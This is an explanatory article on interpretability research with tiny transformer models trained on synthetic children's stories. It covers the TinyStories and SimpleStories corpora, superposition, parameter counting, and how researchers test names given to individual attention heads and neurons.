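# Interpreting tiny language models trained on synthetic stories

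## What a story-trained model is and what interpreting it means

A story model is a small transformer language model trained only on simple synthetic stories. It has between one million and a few tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion. A story model can write a few paragraphs of connected, mostly grammatical English about simple subjects, such as a girl and her dog, but it can do little else. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the parts of a neural network do and how they produce its output. They use story models because they can train one in about a day, examine its parts, change something and train another.

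### The TinyStories corpus

This work goes back to *TinyStories*, in which Eldan and Li (2023), two researchers at Microsoft, asked why small language models wrote so badly. Models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words, even after long training on large amounts of text. Eldan and Li suspected the cause was the breadth of the training text rather than the complexity of English, because a model trained on Wikipedia has to fit a huge number of facts from every discipline into the same weights that hold its grammar. So they built a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but left out most other knowledge.

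GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories and were instructed to use only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. A large model tends to return much the same story when it gets the same request repeatedly, so Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a randomly chosen verb, noun and adjective. They often added a plot requirement. For one story, GPT-3.5 had to use "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and include some dialogue and a bad ending. It wrote about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on it. The corpus contains about two million such stories.

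The effect of model size is easiest to see on a single prompt. Eldan and Li wrote one by hand in which a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder in the park, the ladder falls, she is stuck at the top, and a park ranger shouts out to her. Their 1-million-parameter model has Lucy reply "I'm going to help!" She and the ranger then go to the park, although they are already there, and have lots of fun. Their 28-million-parameter model has Lucy explain that the ladder fell and she is stuck. The ranger lifts her down, and she thanks him and runs off to explore. Eldan and Li used GPT-4 as a grader, and it gave the small model 2 out of 10 for consistency with the prompt and the larger one 9. The 9 is a little generous, because the ranger lifts Lucy "off the ladder" after it has fallen.

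The average grades over about fifty prompts show the same pattern. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters got 6.04 for consistency, while a story model with twelve layers and vectors of only 128 numbers got 7.20. However, the prompts were openings of children's stories, which the story models were specifically trained to continue and GPT-2 was not.

The story models also do not seem to recite their training data. Eldan and Li cut a hundred training stories short, had the models finish them, and found that most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training data. They could not rule out subtler copying, in which a model reuses a plot and changes the details.

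It is still only a hypothesis that small models trained on this corpus write coherently because the corpus is narrow, and it is narrow in several ways at once, with easy words, short sentences, few topics and repetitive plots. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) disputes the common view that small models are coherent because the language is easy. Researchers who only want a fluent small model to study can mostly ignore the cause, but knowing it would help anyone building a different corpus decide what to keep simple.

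### One token's path through the model

A story-trained language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Eldan and Li use the opening "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for" as an illustration. The model has to give high probability to words that could lead to something edible. It makes that prediction at the last token, "for", in the following steps.

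The embedding is a lookup table that replaces "for" with a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 64 entries in the narrowest models that Eldan and Li graded and 1,024 in the widest. The vector runs through the whole network, and every later part reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that connects the layers but does no processing of its own.

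At the start, the vector at "for" holds nothing about Jack or his hunger. A model with no layers at all could predict only from the current token, so it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and could never use anything further back. Attention heads supply what is missing. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, in three steps:

1. From the vector $x_i$ at the current token the head computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and from the vector at each token up to and including the current one a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The $W$s are matrices that training sets.
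2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one.
3. The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each of those tokens, averages the values with the attention weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at the current token.

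The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over from them. A head that gives "hungry" a large weight could therefore add information about hunger to the vector at "for". One task of interpretability is to find out whether any head in a given model does this.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and processes each token position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds that to the stream. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. The heads and the MLP together make a layer, and the models that Eldan and Li graded have one to twelve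 layers.

Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the finished vector at "for" into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

### Loss, and what counts as an interpretation

Training adjusts the parameters to make the real next token more probable. The measure is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that in fact came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the loss of the model is the average over many tokens:

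$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would give a loss of 9.2. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss uses logarithms because they turn this product into a sum. Lowering the loss on a corpus is therefore the same as raising the probability the model assigns to it.

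Among Eldan and Li's eight-layer models, the one with vectors of 64 numbers reached a loss of 2.08 on held-out stories, and the one with vectors of 512 numbers reached 1.20. Assuming the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the narrow model gave the right token a typical probability of about one in eight, and the wide one about three in ten.

Researchers often ablate part of a model, meaning they remove or overwrite it, and report how much the loss rises. A rise of 0.1 means the typical probability the model gives the right token has fallen by about a tenth. These figures are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, because with a finer split the model makes more guesses and each is easier on average.

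Loss also helps determine whether something has been interpreted. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer model by the AI company Anthropic, sets three conditions for a useful way of dividing an MLP into pieces. First, we can say which inputs make each piece active. Second, we can say how changing a piece affects the rest of the model, and this fits with the first description. Third, the pieces together account for a significant portion of what the MLP does, as measured by the loss. A neuron can meet the first condition but fail the other two if it activates on every animal name in a story but has almost no effect on what the model predicts next.

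### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious pieces to start with. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get a model that behaves identically. But the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons during training, though often they don't. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one learns very little from knowing that it is active.

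The leading explanation is superposition. In this field, a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, and researchers work on the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector points in that direction. In a two-dimensional space, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. But features don't have to be at right angles, and if their directions overlap somewhat, the model can store more features than it has dimensions.

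*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that represents red, green and blue as three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The same arrows can represent concepts from a story, with "dog" as $(1, 0)$, "rain" as $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and "birthday" as $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. A scene is stored as the sum of the arrows for the concepts in it. The readout for a concept is the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow, with negative results set to zero.

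| In the scene | Stored vector | Dot products (dog, rain, birthday) | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog, rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| dog, rain, birthday | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the reading is perfect. With two, it identifies the right pair at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel and no concept can be read. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are present at a time, a property called sparsity. Most concepts in text are sparse, since any one sentence is about very few of them.

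The table also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. Suppose the first number of the stored vector is a neuron's activation. It is 0.5 when a dog and rain are both in the scene, and also when dog is the only concept present, at half strength. All three concepts change the activation, so the neuron can't be named after just one of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone specifying them. They trained a very small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged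 as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

Small models have this problem too. When $n$ directions share $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$. For three directions in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5, as in the example. If each of the 1,500 basic words behind TinyStories had its own direction in a residual stream of 64 numbers, some pair would have to overlap by 0.12 or more. That much interference is tolerable, but a wider model storing the same 1,500 concepts would have less.

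A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on in only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it comes on in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will favor the neuron that mixes two meanings because its loss is lower, although nothing here is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that polysemantic neurons alone do not show that superposition is the cause. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations in a much larger set of units.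 Using one assumes only that there are sparse directions to find.

### Why researchers want a small model that can write

Story-trained models need little compute to train. Eldan and Li trained each of the models in their main comparisons in at most 30 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more varied successor to Eldan and Li's corpus, and its models take 12 hours to train on one A100, the next generation of that hardware. Training is therefore fast enough to be part of the experiment. A researcher can change the corpus or the form of the MLP, train both versions and compare them. With a large commercial model, an outside researcher can study only the one set of weights that exists, if the company releases it at all.

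Tiny models also have fewer parts to examine. A model with eight layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers has 2,048 neurons, assuming the usual four neurons per number in each layer, which is few enough for one person to read through. In a one-layer model, no later layer changes the output of the heads and neurons before it affects the prediction.

Researchers have also analyzed smaller networks that only do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. That task is a single arithmetic operation with a known right answer, whereas a story model has to track who "she" refers to, close its quotation marks, and continue in a way that fits a character who is cold or has lost a toy. It does this with the same components as a large language model. Finke and colleagues call story models "model organisms", biology's term for species such as fruit flies and mice.

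A small model, like an animal used in biology research, may lack the trait a researcher cares about. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) trained its own models on TinyStories and expected no highly intricate circuits in them because the text is so simple. Researchers who work upwards from small models are betting that some of what they find will recur in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues made the same bet in 2021 with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

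One question about story models is whether they are easier to interpret than large ones, as Eldan and Li proposed in 2023 based on a few heads and neurons. The overlap figures above give some reason for doubt, since a model with fewer parts may need each part to serve more functions. Another question is what research their quick training has made possible. Even a story model that is as hard to interpret as a large one could still be useful if retraining it takes half a day.

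## Choosing or building the model to study

Researchers can download three families of story models. Eldan and Li released the TinyStories models alongside their corpus of the same name. Nabeshima's *tinymodel* provides TinyModel, a four-layer model built for interpretability work and trained on a cleaned copy of TinyStories. The SimpleStories suite has models of five sizes, all trained on the newer SimpleStories corpus. The table lists the whole SimpleStories suite, TinyModel and a selection of the TinyStories models. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream.

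| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | Total parameters | Share in vocabulary tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 8 | 64 | 50,257 | 3.7M | 86% |
| TinyStories-1Layer-21M | 1 | 1,024 | 50,257 | about 67M | 77% |
| TinyStories-2Layers-33M | 2 | 1,024 | 50,257 | about 80M | 64% |
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 768 | 50,257 | 68M | 57% |
| TinyModel | 4 | 768 | 10,000 | 44M | 35% |
| SimpleStories-1.25M | 4 | 128 | 4,096 | 1.25M | 42% |
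| SimpleStories-5M | 6 | 256 | 4,096 | 5M | 21% |
| SimpleStories-11M | 6 | 384 | 4,096 | 11M | 14% |
| SimpleStories-30M | 10 | 512 | 4,096 | 30M | 7% |
| SimpleStories-35M | 12 | 512 | 4,096 | 35M | 6% |

The totals for the one- and two-layer models are estimates from file sizes. Eldan's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, holds 269 megabytes of weights for the one-layer model (roneneldan, in *TinyStories-1Layer-21M*) and 323 megabytes for the two-layer model (roneneldan, in *TinyStories-2Layers-33M*). At four bytes per weight, these sizes also fit a width of 1,024. The last column is the vocabulary size times the width, divided by the total. TinyModel's vocabulary counts twice because it has separate tables for the embedding and the unembedding.

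### Counting parameters

TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters, about twice what its name suggests, and the vocabulary accounts for most of the gap. The embedding needs one row for every token, so its size is the vocabulary times the width. A layer grows with the square of the width. Its heads together hold four matrices of $d \times d$ numbers, and its MLP holds two of $d \times 4d$, which makes $12d^2$ in all. For a model of this design with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $V$ tokens, the total is roughly

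$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + Vd$$

A model with four layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 28.3 million parameters in its layers and 38.6 million in its embedding. Most of the remaining parameters are in the position vectors, which encode each token's place in the text.

Much of that embedding is unused. Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens for training, but the released files have a row for all 50,257 tokens. About 31 million of the model's 68 million parameters therefore belong to tokens that training never used. Anyone searching the embedding for structure should drop those rows first.

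The parameter counts in the TinyStories model names don't follow a single rule. Finke and colleagues say the counts leave out the embedding. But in *Actual number of parameters?*, the Hugging Face user keenanpepper counted 3,745,984 parameters in TinyStories-1M, and only 529,536 of them are outside the token embedding. With a 10,000-row embedding, the total would be 1,169,536, which keenanpepper took to be the size of the model as trained. That total fits the name "1M", but the same method gives about 37 million for TinyStories-33M, and leaving out the embedding gives about 29 million.

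How parameters are counted matters when comparing models. TinyModel has 44 million parameters and TinyStories-33M has 68 million, but both have four layers of width 768, so the layers an analyst has to explain are the same size. Finke and colleagues recommend counting every parameter when looking for the smallest model that writes grammatical English. They also say their suite sets a new record for the smallest such model, but whether it does depends on the counting method. SimpleStories-1.25M is a third the size of TinyStories-1M as released, but slightly larger than TinyStories-1M without its unused embedding rows.

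The same ambiguity has misled people working on much larger models. Two well-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, estimated how the best model size grows with the computing budget. The 2020 study found that it grows as the 0.73 power of the budget, and the 2022 study found the 0.50 power. With ten times the computing, the best model would be 5.4 times as large by the first estimate and 3.2 times as large by the second. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that much of the disagreement arose because the 2020 study didn't count embedding parameters.

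### Depth and width

Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade their models, and the grades are a useful guide to how many layers a story model needs. For models of width 768, the average grade for consistency with the prompt was 7.25 with one layer, 8.42 with two, 9.01 with four and 9.34 with eight. Twelve layers did no better than eight. Eldan and Li also trained models on TinyStories-Instruct, a variant corpus in which each story follows a short set of instructions, such as words to include or a summary of the plot. For these models, the grade for following instructions rose from 5.81 with one layer to 7.97 with two and 8.44 with four, but adding more layers did not raise it further.

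Increasing width helps most when the model is narrow. Among four-layer models, consistency rose from 3.77 at width 64 to 6.60 at width 128, but only from 8.50 at width 512 to 9.01 at width 768.

Depth also seems to help more with keeping track of context, and width with recalling facts. On a small set of prompts, Eldan and Li found that a one-layer model completed some everyday facts correctly but failed every test of context tracking. A model of width 64 got no facts right but passed some of the context tests. In one example, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the model has to fill in what Lily asks for instead. The one-layer model has her ask her mother again, and an eight-layer model with 2.5 million parameters has her ask her mother for a dog. The four-layer TinyStories-33M has her ask her father for a cat.

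The one-layer result is unsurprising because every head in a one-layer model reads the embeddings directly, so no head can use another head's output. In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can search for information that the first layer has already computed. A four-layer model also has middle layers, which use the results of earlier layers and produce output that later layers process further. For someone who wants to find small circuits, four layers is a reasonable compromise because the model has enough structure to study without being too large to analyze.

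### What TinyModel leaves out

TinyModel's main attraction is a missing step. Most transformers rescale the residual stream each time a set of heads or an MLP reads from it. This step, layer normalization, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

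The division complicates analysis because $\sigma$ depends on every entry in the vector. Suppose the residual stream has four entries and the normalization has no learned scale or shift. A head that detects the word "hungry" adds $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, and a neuron in the next MLP reads the first entry of the normalized vector. If nothing else is in the stream, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the neuron receives 1.41. If a second head adds $(0, 0, 3, -3)$, which encodes something unrelated, the standard deviation rises to 2.24 and the neuron receives 0.45. The first head's output is the same in both cases, but the neuron receives less than a third as much from it in the second.

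In TinyModel, heads and MLPs read the residual stream as it is. The input to a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is then a plain sum over the vectors $o_i$ that the embeddings and the earlier heads and MLPs have written:

$$\text{input} = b + \sum_i w \cdot o_i$$

Each term is one part's contribution and doesn't depend on what the other parts write. In a model with layer normalization, one can fix $\sigma$ at its measured value and calculate a similar sum, but it holds only for that token in that text. Ablating part of the model also makes the sum inaccurate, because it changes $\sigma$. TinyModel has no normalization before the unembedding either, so a neuron's direct effect on the logit for "food" is its activation times a fixed number calculated from the weights alone.

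TinyModel's MLPs use ReLU, so a neuron with a negative input contributes exactly zero and the analyst can ignore it on that token. The TinyStories models instead use a smooth function that lets small negative values through. TinyModel also lacks normalization, which makes the connections between its parts easier to read. The analyst still has to explain the parts themselves, which include 12,288 neurons and attention heads whose softmax is as nonlinear as in other models.

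Nabeshima also cut the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent tokens and replaced everything else with a single marker for unknown tokens. Between 1 and 6% of stories contain the marker, and every ordinary token appears at least 100 times in the training data. The package includes transcoders (sparse stand-ins for the MLPs) and sparse autoencoders for the output of the attention heads, so a user can inspect a latent with one line of code, without first training anything. It's an early release and doesn't run on Python 3.13.

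TinyModel shows that a four-layer story model can learn without layer normalization, which designers normally include because it keeps training stable, especially in deep networks. Nabeshima's documentation gives no loss or story grades, so it is unclear how omitting normalization affects quality. SimpleStories, the project behind the newer suite, keeps a public list of requests from researchers. One request is for models without layer normalization, with a warning that this might not work, and it isn't marked as done. The suite uses the design of Meta's Llama models, which has a simpler form of normalization.

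### Faults in the TinyStories corpus

TinyStories has several faults as a training corpus, one of which is that its stories are formulaic. Finke and colleagues found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%. A model can lower its loss a good deal by memorizing such phrases, and an analyst may then spend a lot of time on an attention head that turns out to complete one of them.

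Another problem is that some stories contain strings of odd symbols, probably from an encoding error, and a model trained on them learns these too. Finke and colleagues found that such symbols accounted for roughly 6 to 10% of the strongest links between one token and the next in the weights of a one-layer TinyStories model.

Duplicates are more serious for anyone who reports a loss. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which trained its own models on the corpus, reports that about 15% of the training stories are copies of others and about 30% of the validation set also appears in the training set. A loss measured on the published validation set therefore partly reflects memorization and will look better than it should. Merging the two sets, removing identical stories, shuffling, and splitting again fixes this. The paper's cleaning also removed the stray symbols, but it left the misspellings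 and the difficult words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had used against instructions.

The corpus also lacks labels, so finding the stories about betrayal, for example, requires reading them. TinyStories-Instruct does list features such as a plot twist or a bad ending, but it covers only six kinds of feature and only a random subset of the stories. The characters are mostly children, and SimpleStories attributes some disturbing content to the instruction to write a bad ending.

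### How SimpleStories was made

Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese. To vary the stories, they set a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature in each prompt, instead of requiring random words as Eldan and Li did. One prompt asks for twelve two-paragraph stories about responsibility that include secret societies, in a lyric style and with inner monologue. The published lists contain 63 themes, 48 topics, 23 styles and 26 narrative features, which makes about 1.8 million combinations, nearly as many as there are stories in each language. Half of the prompts also ask for a point of grammar, such as the progressive aspect, and one third specify a type of author, such as "someone curious".

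A language model can still begin very different stories with the same words, so the prompt also specifies how the story should start, for example with a noun beginning with "p". The stories then differ from the first token onward. Specifying the start also let the team leave out the least likely tokens at each sampling step, so that GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions.

The resulting text is more varied. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of the stories. Some of the phrasing still seems typical of GPT-4o-mini, since "felt a spark of", "felt a rush of" and "felt a sense of" are all among the twenty most common phrases. The stories are also longer, averaging 225 words instead of 175, and about half a school grade harder by a standard readability formula.

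The settings in each prompt can serve as labels for the story, but they record only what GPT-4o-mini was asked to write. To check whether the stories match their labels, Finke and colleagues gave 200 stories back to GPT-4o-mini with the full lists of options. It identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. Random guessing would be right 2 to 4% of the time, so all four labels carry some information. Still, the low score for style suggests that many "noir" or "whimsical" stories aren't recognizably so. Themes can also be hard to identify because they overlap. A story about friendship, for example, is often also about trust. Topic is therefore the best label to start with when training probes.

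### Comparing the models' stories

Finke and colleagues compared their five models with TinyStories-33M. Each model generated 200 stories, and a GPT-based judge scored them from 0 to 100 for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality. They report that their models consistently beat TinyStories-33M on all four, with the clearest gains in coherence and quality. They also write that TinyStories-33M nearly matched their best model on grammar, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller models consistently beating it.

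GPT-4o-mini wrote the SimpleStories corpus, and a judge from the same family may give higher marks to prose like its own, which would also bias the comparison. The models differ in corpus, tokenizer and architecture, so the scores alone can't show which of the three caused the difference in scores.

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, the SimpleStories team trained SimpleStories-35M a second time with GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens. Their own tokenizer has 4,096 and is built around common English prefixes and suffixes such as "un", "ing" and "ly". With the same corpus and architecture, the smaller vocabulary raised coherence by 26.7 points and overall quality by 27.5, even though it cut the model from 65 million parameters to 35 million. The team also trained a version of TinyStories-33M with the Llama architecture. It scored notably better than the original on originality and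 coherence, but lower than SimpleStories-35M on every measure.

These are large effects for a tokenizer. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a custom tokenizer for TinyStories, so we don't know how well a TinyStories model would do with one. Some of the apparent benefit of the new corpus could come from the vocabulary. Their results support a small vocabulary much more firmly than they support the new corpus, at least for story quality.

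A small vocabulary also saves the analyst some work. A table of how strongly each token promotes each other token has 2.5 billion entries with GPT-2's vocabulary and 17 million with 4,096 tokens. However, more words are split into multiple tokens. In the SimpleStories vocabulary, "anxiety" and "pumpkins" are two tokens each, and the model has to use some of its weights to recombine them. An analyst looking for the concept of a pumpkin then has to decide which of the two tokens to look at.

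### Training a new model

Each SimpleStories model trains in 12 hours or less on one A100, so the whole suite would take at most two and a half days. Finke and colleagues also published the code for both the stories and the training, which Eldan and Li had not. The short training time and public code make it practical to build a model for a particular question. *Self-Ablating Transformers*, for example, needed models that switch off parts of themselves, so no existing download would have worked. It used TinyStories because the sentences have clear subjects, verbs and objects, in the hope that this would be enough to produce simple known circuits. One such circuit, for indirect objects, completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

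### Which model for which question

TinyModel is the best starting point for following a computation from one layer to the next, because the contributions to each neuron simply add up and sparse autoencoders and transcoders for it already exist. The one-layer TinyStories model is even simpler, but it will be of little use for studying how models keep track of a story's characters. Checking a published finding about TinyStories-33M requires using that same model, despite its unused rows.

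SimpleStories is useful for studying concepts that the researcher can name in advance, because its stories are labeled. It is also useful for studying the effects of model size, because its five models share a corpus and a tokenizer. However, the models vary in both depth and width, so comparing two of them doesn't show whether depth or width caused a difference between them. A researcher who needs to separate the two effects would have to train a few more models.

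Studying how a model learns requires copies saved during training. The second version of the SimpleStories suite includes such copies at regular intervals. Its models are the same sizes as the first version's, but they were trained for longer and have a vocabulary of 4,019 tokens. Another option is Timaeus' *dodecahedron-32m-v2*, which has 53 copies from step 1 to step 9,536, most densely spaced at the start, when a model changes fastest. Timaeus trained it on about 40 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the length of TinyStories, using eight H100 processors, a newer generation than the A100. Retraining it with a change would take considerably more than one graphics card running overnight.

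## Reading individual attention heads and neurons

The simplest way to study a story model is to pick one attention head or neuron, look at what it responds to and give it a name, such as "subject pronouns". Eldan and Li did this in 2023 and concluded that small story models are easier to interpret than large ones. They gave only a few examples, which look convincing. Researchers who have since scored hundreds of neurons found that most names fit much less well.

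### From a pattern to a tested name

To read a head, a researcher runs a passage through the model and plots the attention weights as a grid, with a row for each current token and a column for each earlier one. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line, while one that attends to the same word from every position produces a vertical stripe. To read a neuron, the researcher runs a collection of texts through the model, records the neuron's activation at every token, and lists the tokens with the highest activations, each in its sentence. In both cases, the researcher then names the head or neuron after what the examples have in common.

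At this point the name is a guess, and there are two ways to test it. One is to run the model on new text. A good name predicts where the neuron will be active and where it will be inactive, so the new text should include examples that are close to the named concept but don't fit it. For a supposed "animals" neuron, these might include a toy bear and the word "barked" in a sentence that names no animal.

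The other test is to change the part and watch the output. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on TinyStories and found a neuron that seemed to represent hunger. They gave the model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" and forced the neuron's activation to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "point" rose. This is the result we would expect if the neuron represents hunger, and a list of its top examples alone could not have shown it.

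The second test matters even more for heads than for neurons. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention plots as a source of hypotheses that ablation must confirm. A plot shows where a head draws information from, but not what information it carries over. Attention weights must also sum to one, so a head has to attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to add. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes early studies of BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once, which found that most of its heads attended mainly to punctuation and special marker tokens. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

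Ways to ablate a head include zero ablation, which replaces its output with zeros, and resampling ablation, which replaces it with the head's output on some other text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked the rise in loss from each method through the training of a small transformer. This was enough to distinguish several kinds of head, including heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The two methods mostly agreed, though one head's loss curve had a peak that appeared only under zero ablation. A surprising ablation result is therefore worth checking with a second method.

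### Sixteen heads in a single layer

Eldan and Li examined the attention heads of a model with one layer, 16 heads and a width of 1,024. They used a single short passage, most of which the model wrote itself. In it, Lucy is looking for a banana, Tom offers to help, and they go to the park, find the banana and decide to eat it together.

Several heads each attended at a different fixed distance. Three others seemed to follow particular words. "The" and "a" attended to "banana" in one head and to "park" in another, while in the third most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li thought this split made sense because a model can usually predict "the", "and" or a comma from the last few words. Those words rarely determine which noun comes after "the", so the model also has to attend to the people and things already in the story.

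In the "banana" head, the word "the" in "the park" also attended to "banana", yet the model correctly wrote "park" next. Either other parts of the model outweighed this head, or the head carried little information at that point. The attention plot can't show which explanation is right. Ablating the head would have, but Eldan and Li did not run any ablations.

Attention heads are easier to interpret in this experiment because the model has only one layer, so no later layer can rework a head's output. In a deeper model, a head may write information that only matters several layers later, which makes its role harder to see from the text it processes.

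But a single layer also limits what these heads can do. They read the embeddings directly, so the score between "the" and "banana" depends only on those two tokens and their positions. It would be the same whether Lucy was looking for the banana or throwing it away. Eldan and Li write that some heads attend to the main topic of the story, but a head in this model can pick out the topic only if the word itself indicates it. The "banana" head more likely favors a class of nouns, perhaps foods or small objects, and the "park" head may favor places. Replacing "banana" with "soup", "ball" and "school" in the same passage would be a quick check.

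One passage also can't show whether a head has a second function. The *Primer* reports a study of GPT-2 Small that looked at the ten most important concepts in each head's output. Most heads appeared to do several things, and only about 10% appeared to do just one.

### Four neurons in the smallest model

To study neurons, Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through their eight-layer model with 1 million parameters and looked for the tokens with the highest activations. They chose the first two neurons of layer 7, the first neuron of layer 6, and neuron 54 of layer 7, which had the largest activation they recorded. They printed five or six sentences for each neuron.

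Their names fit the printed sentences, but narrower names often fit too:

| Neuron | Eldan and Li's name | What the printed sentences also share | A sentence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, no. 1 | Pronouns that are the subject | All six have "I" or "we" at the start of someone's speech | She ran home. |
| Layer 7, no. 2 | Actions | Four of the six contain "push" or "pushed" | Lily sang a song. |
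| Layer 6, no. 1 | Adjectives | All six have an adjective between "the" and a noun | The apple was delicious. |
| Layer 7, no. 54 | First appearance of the protagonist | All five contain "named" | Tim had a dog named Max. |

If the layer 6 neuron doesn't activate on "delicious" in "The apple was delicious", it doesn't respond to adjectives in general. It may respond to positions just before a noun, which would help the model predict the next token. If neuron 54 activates on "Max", it probably responds to any name after "named". That would be useful for a TinyStories model to learn, because many of the stories introduce "a little girl named" somebody.

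The narrower names may be wrong, but six top examples aren't enough to decide between them and the broader ones, especially when the examples come from only 20 stories. Two of the sentences for the "actions" neuron are about pushing and pulling a box that won't open, and they seem to come from the same story.

The top examples also leave out most of a neuron's activations. A neuron that is active on 5% of tokens activates 400 times in these 20 stories, and the reader sees six of those activations. The weaker ones may follow another pattern, and they may matter more in total because there are so many. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues for explaining the whole range of activations for this reason, and it cites studies in which explanations based only on the highest activations were easy to manipulate.

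### The comparison with GPT-2 XL

Eldan and Li then looked at two neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found no apparent role for either. The sentences that most activated one neuron mention playing in the fog, a grumpy nurse and a girl phoning her friends. These two neurons are their only evidence that neurons are harder to interpret in large models.

*TinyStories* shows four of the small model's 2,048 neurons, a total that assumes its MLPs have the usual width. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons according to OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a figure that matches 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

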